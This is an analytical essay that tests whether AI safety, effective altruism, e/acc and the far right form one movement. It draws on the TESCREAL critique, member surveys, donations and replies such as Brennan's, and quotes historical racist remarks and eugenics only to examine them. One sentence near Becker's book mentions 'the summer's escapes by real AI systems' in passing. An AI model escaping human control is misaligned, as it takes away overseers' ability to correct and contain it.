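The argument about ancestry begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted people he considered fit to have more children, and his followers also wanted the "unfit" to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to improve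 themselves or their children and the state no longer decides who may have children. The Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists developed their own versions of transhumanism, and former Extropians then helped start rationalism and longtermism.

Ancestry alone doesn't discredit an idea. Galton also introduced statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. So Gebru and Torres also need to show that eugenic attitudes survived, and they have some evidence. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. After Torres found the message in 2023, Bostrom apologised and repudiated it, but Torres complained that he had not withdrawn the claim about intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the danger that less intelligent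 people would have more children until civilisation could no longer cope. He thought evolution was too slow for this to matter before other technologies overtook it. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120, according to Carla Cremer, a former member.

Some of the bundle's most influential members clearly thought this way. It is harder to say whether ordinary members do, though LessWrong readers' openness to "human biodiversity" gives Gebru and Torres some support.

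None of the seven terms in TESCREAL refers to neoreaction. Gebru and Torres make a claim about ancestry and belief, and the link their paper draws to the far right is eugenics, which began more than a century before Yarvin's blog. They have since said that Trump's second presidency supports TESCREAL ideals, especially because he worked closely with Musk.

### What they say about building AGI

Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should stop trying to build AGI. Their main practical reason is that nobody can test it properly. An engineer tests a bridge by working out what it must carry and checking that it can. A machine that is supposed to do anything has no fixed requirements to test against, and its makers don't agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while an early book on the subject describes software with its own worries and feelings.

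Their example is Galactica, which Meta released in 2022 as a system that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and do much else. Meta withdrew the public version after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

They also object to the harm the attempt does to other people. OpenAI's contractors paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models did poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres accuse AI companies of using the language of safety to avoid responsibility for such harms. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, as Lesan does, and to work out safety tests for each.

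The argument about testing is the strongest in the paper, and it doesn't depend on any link between transhumanism and eugenics. It also puts Gebru and Torres closer to Yudkowsky than they might like. They want companies to abandon AGI because they think building it harms people now and no one can make it safe by ordinary engineering, while he wants governments to ban superintelligence because he thinks it would kill everyone. Meeting either demand would require a company to stop much of its most ambitious work.

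### A family dispute

Torres first explained the split in June 2023, in the Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The essay places "doomers" at one end of a range and "accelerationists" at the other, with more moderate positions in between, such as the Future of Life Institute's request for a six-month pause. According to Torres, everyone in the range hopes that technology will end scarcity and ageing and fill the galaxy with trillions of descendants, and they all see superintelligent AI as the most direct way to get there. As AI improved, some of them began to worry that it would kill everyone before it could achieve any of this.

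Torres wrote the essay on effective accelerationism (e/acc) after OpenAI's board fired Altman that November. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres places e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart, and both three feet from AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Torres uses "effective altruists" mainly to mean longtermists, since many others in the movement care more about poverty or animals.

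People who see one movement attribute the small split to two disagreements, over how dangerous AI is and over what civilisation should maximise. Longtermists think AI may well destroy humanity, so they want governments to slow it down. Verdon, e/acc's best-known founder, puts the chance at "zero or near zero", and accelerationists think the best defence against a dangerous AI is many good ones. Verdon also wants civilisation to capture and use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want it to produce as much value as possible, which many of them understand as happiness.

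Torres thinks these differences are small compared with what the two sides share. Both want to settle other galaxies and have a much larger population, and both fear stagnation. Both also use the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord proposed a further level for the whole universe. Verdon thinks longtermists are too attached to the human species. Torres replies that leading longtermists would happily see people turn into something else, and quotes Ord's warning that keeping humanity as it is for ever "may also squander our legacy".

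The best evidence for this account comes from the doomers. Someone on Twitter asked for a version of e/acc that left out nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI warfare and surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that the term for this was "doomer". Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after the board fired Altman, called himself "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. Yudkowsky still wanted the same future after he came to think AI was dangerous, as one would expect if the two sides differ mainly about risk.

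Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how people with the same values could end up on opposite sides. A year's delay in settling the galaxy would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But if civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of what there is to gain, while extinction loses all of it. Making extinction one percentage point less likely would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, which is one percent of a billion, and Bostrom's own estimate was slightly higher. Someone who accepts this reasoning should be willing to wait a very long time if they think AI is dangerous, but has no reason to wait if they agree with Verdon that the danger is about zero.

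The account fits Verdon better than it fits Andreessen. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Andreessen's remark that slowing AI is "a form of murder" as expressing a longtermist obligation, but the deaths he had in mind were from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. A person can want to prevent those without caring about the distant future. Torres also uses the term "existential risks" very loosely in writing that Andreessen worries about them as much as longtermists do, except that for him the risk is slow progress.

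Andreessen accepted the label. For a while in 2023, his Twitter profile included "AI accelerationist" and "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He may have been joking, since people in politics often adopt an insult to show that it doesn't hurt. Still, the profile shows that he knew of the theory and didn't mind being grouped with people such as Yudkowsky, whose followers he described as a cult that June.

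Torres sees accelerationists and doomers as variants of the same movement, and so decided against adding a letter to TESCREAL for e/acc. The essay describes Land as a far-right racist with "some connection" to e/acc, but doesn't use him to explain the split. Torres's claim is about what the two sides believe, and Torres considers them "equally dangerous in their own ways".

In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres describes the shared view as a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. That description fits Anthropic quite well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build AGI, or Verdon, who doesn't much mind whether people stay in control.

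### The same circle of people

Ian Duncan, a software engineer, focuses more on whom the two sides know than on what they believe. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, published eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Duncan (2026) describes the people warning about AI as "a social scene" held together by friendship, money and sex, rather than a secret society. He recounts a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people sang and listened to readings about the possible end of humanity. At the darkest point, the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Some of those present worked for organisations that build AI, and others for organisations that try to contain it.

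Duncan accuses the rationalists of nurturing "race science, and an affection for autocracy". He also covers neoreaction and describes Yarvin's ideas reaching the vice president's office. A summary of his essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), explains the split through Thiel. In this account, Thiel funded both the rationalists and Yarvin, so a single faction was dividing when he called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

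Thiel's support for both the tech right and AI safety is weaker evidence of a single movement than it seems, because a patron with wide interests can support unrelated groups. He has also backed floating cities, which aren't usually considered part of AI safety.

Duncan's evidence is more useful for deciding who should check the AI companies. Huxiu reports that he complains that the evaluators and the people they evaluate come from one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. Duncan accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but he wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic would satisfy him only if they came from outside that circle too.

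### Race science and contempt for democracy

Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book about neoreaction and the alt-right, starts with Yarvin and traces his connection back to the rationalists. She discussed him in Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, an interview about the far right's ties to Silicon Valley and its hostility to democracy. She says Yarvin found his first readers on Overcoming Bias. Her claim is about people and where they met, and it depends on neoreaction. She had no split to explain when the interview appeared in May 2022, the month e/acc got its name.

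The anthropologist Shane Greene also includes neoreaction in the movement. In *Future Monsters (Revolution of the Crabs)*, an extract from a book on human extinction, Greene (2026) treats Bostrom's remarks on race, what Land calls "hyper-racism" and Yarvin's monarchism as parts of a transhumanist outlook that billionaires have adopted, in which the rulers hope to escape death and leave everyone else behind. This claim is mainly about belief, but contempt for equality connects these writers more convincingly than hopes for technology do. The claim is weakest for Yarvin, who thinks that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little, an unusual view for a transhumanist.

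### Serving the rich

Other critics judge the two sides by whom they help. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis calls the quarrel with Trump's White House a "blood feud" and denies that Trump's hatred of the world's poor is behind it. This claim is about political effect and does not depend on the existence of neoreaction.

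The split is easy to explain if the rich choose a philosophy to justify their wealth. Effective altruism justifies a billionaire's fortune if he gives it away well, while e/acc holds that building the company was already the best thing he could do, so he doesn't need to give the money away. But AI safety groups ask for laws that investors spend millions of dollars to defeat, and they would be unlikely to do that if their philosophy served only the rich.

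In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation during the administration's campaign, Futrelle (2026) calls effective altruism "the techbro creed" and says it has far worse faults than the doomerism Trump complained about. His criticism, too, does not rely on Yarvin. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), AI ethics researchers have a related explanation. They think wealthy people fear extinction in particular because most smaller harms from AI will fall on others.

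In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) notes that Musk's company SpaceX sold shares in June 2026 partly on the promise that superintelligence was near. She argues that such promises come from cult-like beliefs that have spread from the fringes of the industry into public debate. These beliefs include both the hope and the threat that AI will transform everything, so a warning from Anthropic and a sales pitch from SpaceX can strengthen the same assumption. Her argument concerns how these beliefs affect the economy and democracy, and it doesn't rest on neoreaction either.

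The science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* that Yudkowsky, the longtermists, Andreessen, Musk and Jeff Bezos share a belief that technology will save humanity. In his view, this belief lets them treat the world's problems as engineering problems, see the endless growth of technology companies as a moral duty, and hope to escape death. Becker doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive, and to anyone who shares that doubt, the two sides are arguing about the character of an imaginary being. The summer's escapes by real AI systems have made the cautious side's fears look less imaginary. The book discusses neoreaction, but its main argument doesn't depend on it.

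In *The rise of end times fascism*, a 2025 essay in The Guardian, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor argue that rich men who plan company-run cities or colonies on Mars and nationalists who want a fortified America both expect disaster and intend to save only the people they have chosen. This is a claim about political effect, and it covers neoreactionary ideas, since the company-run cities closely resemble Yarvin's statelets. The movement they describe can include both Thiel and Bannon, who disagree completely about AI, but it has little to do with the AI safety researchers whom Gebru and Torres put near the centre of theirs.

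## Does the split refute the one-bloc claim?

Critics who call rationalist AI safety and the far right one movement may mean that the two have a common origin, share people and money, hold the same beliefs, work together politically, or have similar effects on the world. The open conflict of recent years is strong evidence against a political alliance, some evidence against shared people, money and beliefs, and almost none against a common origin or similar effects.

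| Version of the claim | What would support it | How much open conflict counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Founders who took their main ideas from the same people | Hardly at all, since movements with one origin often become enemies |
| People and money | The same members, staff and donors on both sides | Somewhat, if people have had to choose a side |
| Shared beliefs | People who hold one side's views tending to hold the other's too | Somewhat, depending on what the quarrel is about |
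| Political alliance | Joint campaigns, and money for the same candidates and laws | A great deal |
| Similar effects | The same results from both sides' work, which would not have happened without it | Very little, since enemies can bring about the same result |

### Common origin

Sacks's quarrel with Amodei is no evidence about who learned what from whom in 2007. Groups with a common origin can still become enemies, as Catholics and Protestants did for generations after Protestantism began within the Catholic Church.

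Shared websites don't establish a common origin either. Yarvin, who founded neoreaction, started his blog two years before LessWrong existed, and he credits the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle and several libertarian economists with his main ideas. Yudkowsky started among the Extropians. Neither man founded his movement on the other's work. Some neoreactionaries did come from the rationalist community, however. Anissimov had worked for Yudkowsky's institute, and a few others saw themselves as rationalists who had left LessWrong because they couldn't discuss politics freely there.

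Gebru and Torres go back much further, to Galton and eugenics. A contributor to the EA Forum applied the same method to critics of technology, tracing the academic left's suspicion of progress through 19th-century romantic reactionaries to early Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. The contributor gave the result a 23-term acronym. One reader asked whether it was satire. Another found it hard to believe that secular people who think the Singularity is silly are secretly taking sides in an old theological dispute. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets could raise much the same objection to being linked to Galton. To show that eugenic attitudes survive, a critic needs evidence about people alive now.

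### Members and their politics

Effective altruists mostly place themselves on the left. In *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, 76.6 per cent leaned left and 2.9 per cent leaned right. Forlini reported that 70 per cent leaned left in the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents. Another 11.9 per cent chose the centre, 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian and 4.5 per cent leaned right.

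That looks like a small move to the right, but few people crossed over. The researchers could trace 520 people who had called themselves left or centre-left in 2022 and answered the question again in 2024. Three of them had moved to the centre-right and none to the right. (Most of the 2022 respondents could not be matched, and nobody knows how well the volunteers who answer these surveys represent the movement.)

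Rationalists are more mixed, with many more libertarians, but few of them choose neoreaction when a survey offers it. LessWrong's 2023 survey had 558 responses, and 493 of those people picked a political label. Ten chose "Conservative" and six, or 1.2 per cent, chose "Reactionary". The reactionary share was 2.5 per cent in 2012 and 1.9 per cent in 2014, but the surveys offered different lists of labels, so these figures don't make a proper trend.

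Alexander's older reader surveys probably exaggerate how many of his readers followed Curtis Yarvin, because of how they worded the question. They offered the label "neoreactionary" with Singapore as the example, and Alexander came to think that this attracted people who admired Singapore but didn't know what the word meant. For the 2022 survey he changed the example to Yarvin's writings, and the share choosing the label fell by more than half. *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 respondents, so a small sample doesn't explain the drop. However, some of the drop may have been real, since the share choosing "alt-right" also fell by about a third, although Alexander hadn't changed that option.

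Another weakness of a list of labels is that people can pick only one. An older questionnaire, *SSC Survey*, avoided this by asking "Do you identify as a neoreactionary?" separately from similar questions about effective altruism, transhumanism and LessWrong, so respondents could report belonging to both camps. The 2024 survey of Alexander's readers also allows a check on overlap, because it asked about both politics and membership of these communities. Among readers who identified as effective altruists, five called themselves neoreactionary and three alt-right, less than 1 per cent in each case. Nearly half were liberals and another 30.5 per cent were social democrats. Readers who identified with LessWrong were less likely than the rest to choose the conservative, neoreactionary or alt-right label.

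Few of these people support Trump. In *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), readers gave him an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight years later, after he had won again with the tech right's help, *ACX Survey Results 2025* found that 7.4 per cent of 5,975 respondents viewed him favourably, up from 4.3 per cent the year before. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which covered LessWrong and related sites, reported 358 registered Democrats and 72 registered Republicans, though Americans who had not registered with any party outnumbered either group.

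The surveys are good evidence that the two sides have different members, but weaker evidence about influence, because a patron such as Thiel counts for no more in a survey than a student who reads the blog.

### Donors and investors

Political donations support the same conclusion as the surveys. The most extreme figures come from a hostile source, the conservative Bull Moose Project's report *The $43 Billion Machine*. It says that Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, and that Democrats received 99.8 per cent of the $611 million in political gifts from the whole donor network.

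The exact value of the second figure, 99.8 per cent, is doubtful, though the network's donations do favour Democrats. In a press release about the report, the Bull Moose Project applies the same percentage instead to the donations of Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The network also includes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who gives heavily to Democrats but published a book in 2025 arguing for optimism about AI. Another member is Bankman-Fried, who said he had secretly given Republicans about as much as he gave Democrats.

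Smaller donors behave similarly. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees were giving unusually large sums directly to candidates who favoured stricter AI rules, such as Bores and Wiener, both Democrats. An effective altruist wrote in *coming around to political donations* that the candidates she supported had "mostly been Democrats so far, but party isn't my goal". Others do have a partisan goal. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* advised American readers to give to political candidates, chiefly because Trump had tried to overturn an election he lost.

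Commercial investments connect the two sides much more closely. Thiel's Founders Fund has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI. Critics can make a good case that the same investors profit from both sides. But investors buy shares because they expect them to rise, so Founders Fund could invest in Anthropic without sharing its views.

### Beliefs that go together

If several beliefs form a bundle, a person who holds one of them should be more likely than other people to hold the rest. Readers can check this for LessWrong in *2014 Survey Results*, which lists correlations between answers. A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

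People who agreed with the mission of Yudkowsky's institute also gave higher odds that someone alive today would live to be a thousand (a correlation of 0.29) and that doctors would one day revive people frozen after death (0.22). The correlations are modest, but they support Gebru and Torres's claim that concern about AI goes together with transhumanist hopes.

On LessWrong in 2014, belief in racial differences seems to have gone with ordinary right-wing opinions rather than fear of AI. People who accepted "human biodiversity" tended to be less favourable to feminism (−0.36), immigration (−0.26) and a higher minimum wage (−0.26). The list of correlations goes down to about 0.1 and includes none between human biodiversity and the institute's mission. The list may be incomplete, but any relationship between the two was probably weak.

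Gebru and Torres have better survey evidence for a different charge, that transhumanists have revived eugenics as a matter of personal choice. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 67.8 per cent of respondents would be willing to have a child genetically modified for improvement, such as to make the child more intelligent or less likely to develop schizophrenia. Many people would consider preventing schizophrenia medicine, which makes the result harder to interpret. A parent's choice is also very different from forced sterilisation. But the wish to have more intelligent children was evidently common among ordinary members, not just famous philosophers.

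Two sides can fight over one belief and still share many others. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, compares the split to American politics. Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree about everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want citizens to elect their leaders and be free to criticise them. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share several assumptions that outsiders may not: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligent beings descended from us can and should spread across the stars.

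This is a large concession from a critic of TESCREAL, and it seems broadly right. But the assumptions don't link AI safety to the far right in particular. Yarvin doubts that more intelligence is much use, so he could hardly agree that AI will decide the future. Land comes closest to sharing them, but he expects no humans to be left to enjoy the stars. Many Democrats in Silicon Valley also hold the beliefs that Yudkowsky shares with Andreessen.

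### Criticisms of TESCREAL

Brennan's essay contains the fullest reply to Torres, though Brennan is not neutral, having helped process the results of LessWrong's 2014 survey. Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts them all, but effective altruists commonly worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven. A contributor to the EA Forum similarly wrote that the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is, and that people don't form a single movement just because they debate one another in the same parts of the internet.

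Defenders of the term can answer that a bundle doesn't need unanimity. Christians disagree about the Pope, and many have never read Augustine, but "Christianity" is still a useful word. Gebru and Torres also rely on the same few people recurring as founders, donors and authors, which would be true even if most members knew nothing about it. This is a good answer for a historian explaining why companies began trying to build AGI, but a poor one when Torres calls the whole movement dangerous, because that judgement includes the person buying malaria nets as well as Bostrom.

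Torres argues that the movement is dangerous mainly because its philosophy seems to justify almost any sacrifice of people alive today if trillions of future lives are at stake. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases and that few people act on them. Effective altruists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to an appalling conclusion. Those who have devoted their careers to AI think the danger is fairly likely and fairly close, so they don't rely on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future.

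The reply is more persuasive about AI than about the philosophy. Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that the danger lies in doing so. Nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following an argument. Bankman-Fried told Tyler Cowen in 2022 that he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud, and that every large movement includes some people who do evil. Both points are true, but a critic may reasonably ask whether a movement that praises bold calculation will attract more than its share of reckless people.

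Brennan's most useful argument is that the dispute is really about facts. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. On his principles even that would justify drastic action, and longtermists concentrate on other dangers only because they think those dangers are greater. Whatever their philosophy, people will worry about AI if they think it could kill everyone within 30 years, and about something else if they don't. If so, the history of transhumanism can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres would presumably reply that the philosophy made people too ready to believe the forecast. It may have, but finding out requires examining the forecast itself.

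The essay is weaker on what Torres wants instead. Torres has written that people should slow down or completely halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. This is a fair question about Torres's politics, but it has no bearing on whether the seven ideologies belong together, and it doesn't apply to Gebru, who wants companies to keep building AI systems for defined tasks. Brennan has a better point about enforcement. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a ban on advanced AI, but Torres also supports a moratorium and hasn't explained how governments could enforce it without threatening force.

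### Political alliance

The split refutes the claim that AI safety and the tech right are allies. Allies support the same laws and candidates and defend each other from attack. These two groups have opposed each other over SB 1047, state AI laws and the 2026 midterms, and Trump's officials have treated effective altruism as an enemy. The evidence against other versions of the one-bloc claim is less direct.

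A split that began in 2022 can't rule out an earlier alliance, but there is little sign of one. In the years when neoreactionaries and rationalists shared blogs, Yarvin was telling his followers to stay out of politics, so the neoreactionaries had no campaign for rationalists to join.

AI safety has some allies on the nationalist right, including Bannon. If "the far right" includes him, as many people would say, then part of AI safety cooperates with part of the far right on this subject. But this alliance opposes Andreessen and Sacks, and is not the movement that Torres or Sandifer describes.

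Hostility can also change people's politics. In 2024 a contributor to the EA Forum worried that sustained attacks from the left, through the TESCREAL label, would lead rationalists to drift into alliances with the right. But the heavier attack came from Trump's officials, which by the same reasoning should push effective altruists further towards the Democrats.

### Similar effects

Movements that oppose each other can still produce the same result. People who feared AI helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first big investor. If this made powerful AI arrive sooner, then AI safety and e/acc have pushed toward the same outcome.

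To prove this, a critic would have to show what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind's founders might have found another investor, and Google and others would surely have pursued the technology without Anthropic. But competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has been intense, and some of their best researchers joined because they cared about safety. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total effect, and the split doesn't help to produce one.

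The effects are easier to compare in legislation, where they are mostly opposite. AI safety groups supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while the tech right tried to stop states from having such laws at all. These laws require companies to report dangerous incidents, which is a meaningful change even if a critic who wants nobody to build AGI may consider it trivial.

### Friendship and enmity as proof

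Some versions of the one-bloc claim treat every possible relationship as confirmation. Thiel's funding of Yudkowsky's institute counts as evidence that they belonged to the same movement, and his denunciation of Yudkowsky counts as evidence that the movement was dividing, as in the Chinese summary of Duncan's essay. If no relationship between them could count against the claim, neither fact supports it.

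Probability makes the mistake easy to see. Suppose a person thinks the one-bloc claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and considers friendship and enmity between Thiel and Yudkowsky equally likely. The chance she gives the claim now must equal the average of the chances she would give it after learning either fact:

P(claim) = P(friends) × P(claim if friends) + P(enemies) × P(claim if enemies)

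Suppose someone gives the one-bloc claim a 50 per cent chance and thinks the two groups are equally likely to be friends or enemies. If learning that they are friends would raise her estimate to 70 per cent, learning that they are enemies has to lower it to 30, because 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. She can decide that neither fact matters, which would be reasonable if the claim is only about ancestry, but she can't let both of them raise her estimate.

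Torres partly answers this objection by being specific. Torres describes the split as a family dispute and names two particular disagreements, one of them about how dangerous AI is, so the account could turn out to be wrong. If danger were the main disagreement, people who gave AI similar odds of ending humanity should want similar policies. But Musk puts the danger about as high as many AI safety researchers do, and he has still raced to build AI. Some of the quarrel must therefore be about how much risk a person may impose on everyone else. Torres leaves out this difference in values, though one example isn't enough to refute the account.

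### The charge of tolerating race science

Defenders of AI safety can make the opposite mistake and treat an attack from the right as proof of innocence, but two groups can hate each other and have the same fault. Trump's allies attacked effective altruists over their concern about foreigners, shrimp and machines, not over theories of racial difference, so their hostility is no evidence about that charge.

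A left-leaning membership doesn't answer it either. In *2014 Survey Results*, at least 330 of the 1,321 people who rated human biodiversity, or a quarter, gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Only 67 respondents to the survey called themselves conservative, and only 29 chose neoreactionary on a separate question. Even if all of them agreed with the idea, more than two-thirds of those who agreed must have been other people, mostly self-described liberals, libertarians or social democrats. The surveys that show LessWrong wasn't neoreactionary therefore also show that the idea was respectable there among people who weren't neoreactionaries.

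The figures are twelve years old, from before most of today's AI safety researchers had jobs in the field, and some respondents may have taken "human biodiversity" to mean something milder. In *SSC Survey 2017 Results*, Alexander's readers rated how favourably they viewed it, and their average was slightly lower, at 2.7. No survey of people now working on AI safety seems to have included the question.

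Accusing a community of tolerating an idea is also different from accusing it of believing the idea. A person can argue with an idea at length without accepting it, as Alexander did with neoreaction, but a community can still be too tolerant of the people it associates with. In 2024 Alexander reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, a conservative writer who had admitted and apologised for publishing racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier. An effective altruist complained on the EA Forum that the review was almost naive about what Hanania still believed. A fair judgment of the charge depends on cases like this one, on who gets invited to speak and on what happens when members object, not on Hegseth's opinion of effective altruism.

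### Sacks's network of doomers

Sacks argues much as the one-bloc theorists do, though he reaches the opposite conclusion about whose side AI safety is on. He starts from shared donors, above all Moskovitz, and infers a single "Doomer Industrial Complex". Conservative writers add friendships and marriages to the evidence, such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky. The Bull Moose Project describes the result as a $43 billion pipeline into left-of-centre causes, although donors have pledged but not yet given $37.8 billion of that. Duncan's account of a Berkeley social scene, used as evidence that one movement stretches to Yarvin, would support Sacks's argument equally well.

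The two claims can't both be right about political alliance, since AI safety can hardly be both an arm of the Democratic Party and a partner of the people who put Trump in office. They can both be true only as claims about who knows whom, because the American technology industry is small enough that nearly everyone important in it is connected to nearly everyone else. Judged by his connections, Sacks himself belongs to the doomers' network. He wrote a book with Thiel, who used to fund Yudkowsky's institute, and he worked at PayPal, as did Musk, another donor to AI safety. These connections don't show that Sacks fears superintelligence.

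Sacks has the better evidence that the network he describes acts together. Many of the groups he complains about want similar laws, share staff and depend on the same foundation, which chooses them because of their work on AI. The donors he names did fund a movement. But he is wrong to infer from the network's existence that the public's fear is manufactured and the danger is imaginary.

The evidence for the one-bloc claim is weaker on funding, because Yudkowsky's institute and Yarvin's company could both take Thiel's money without working together.
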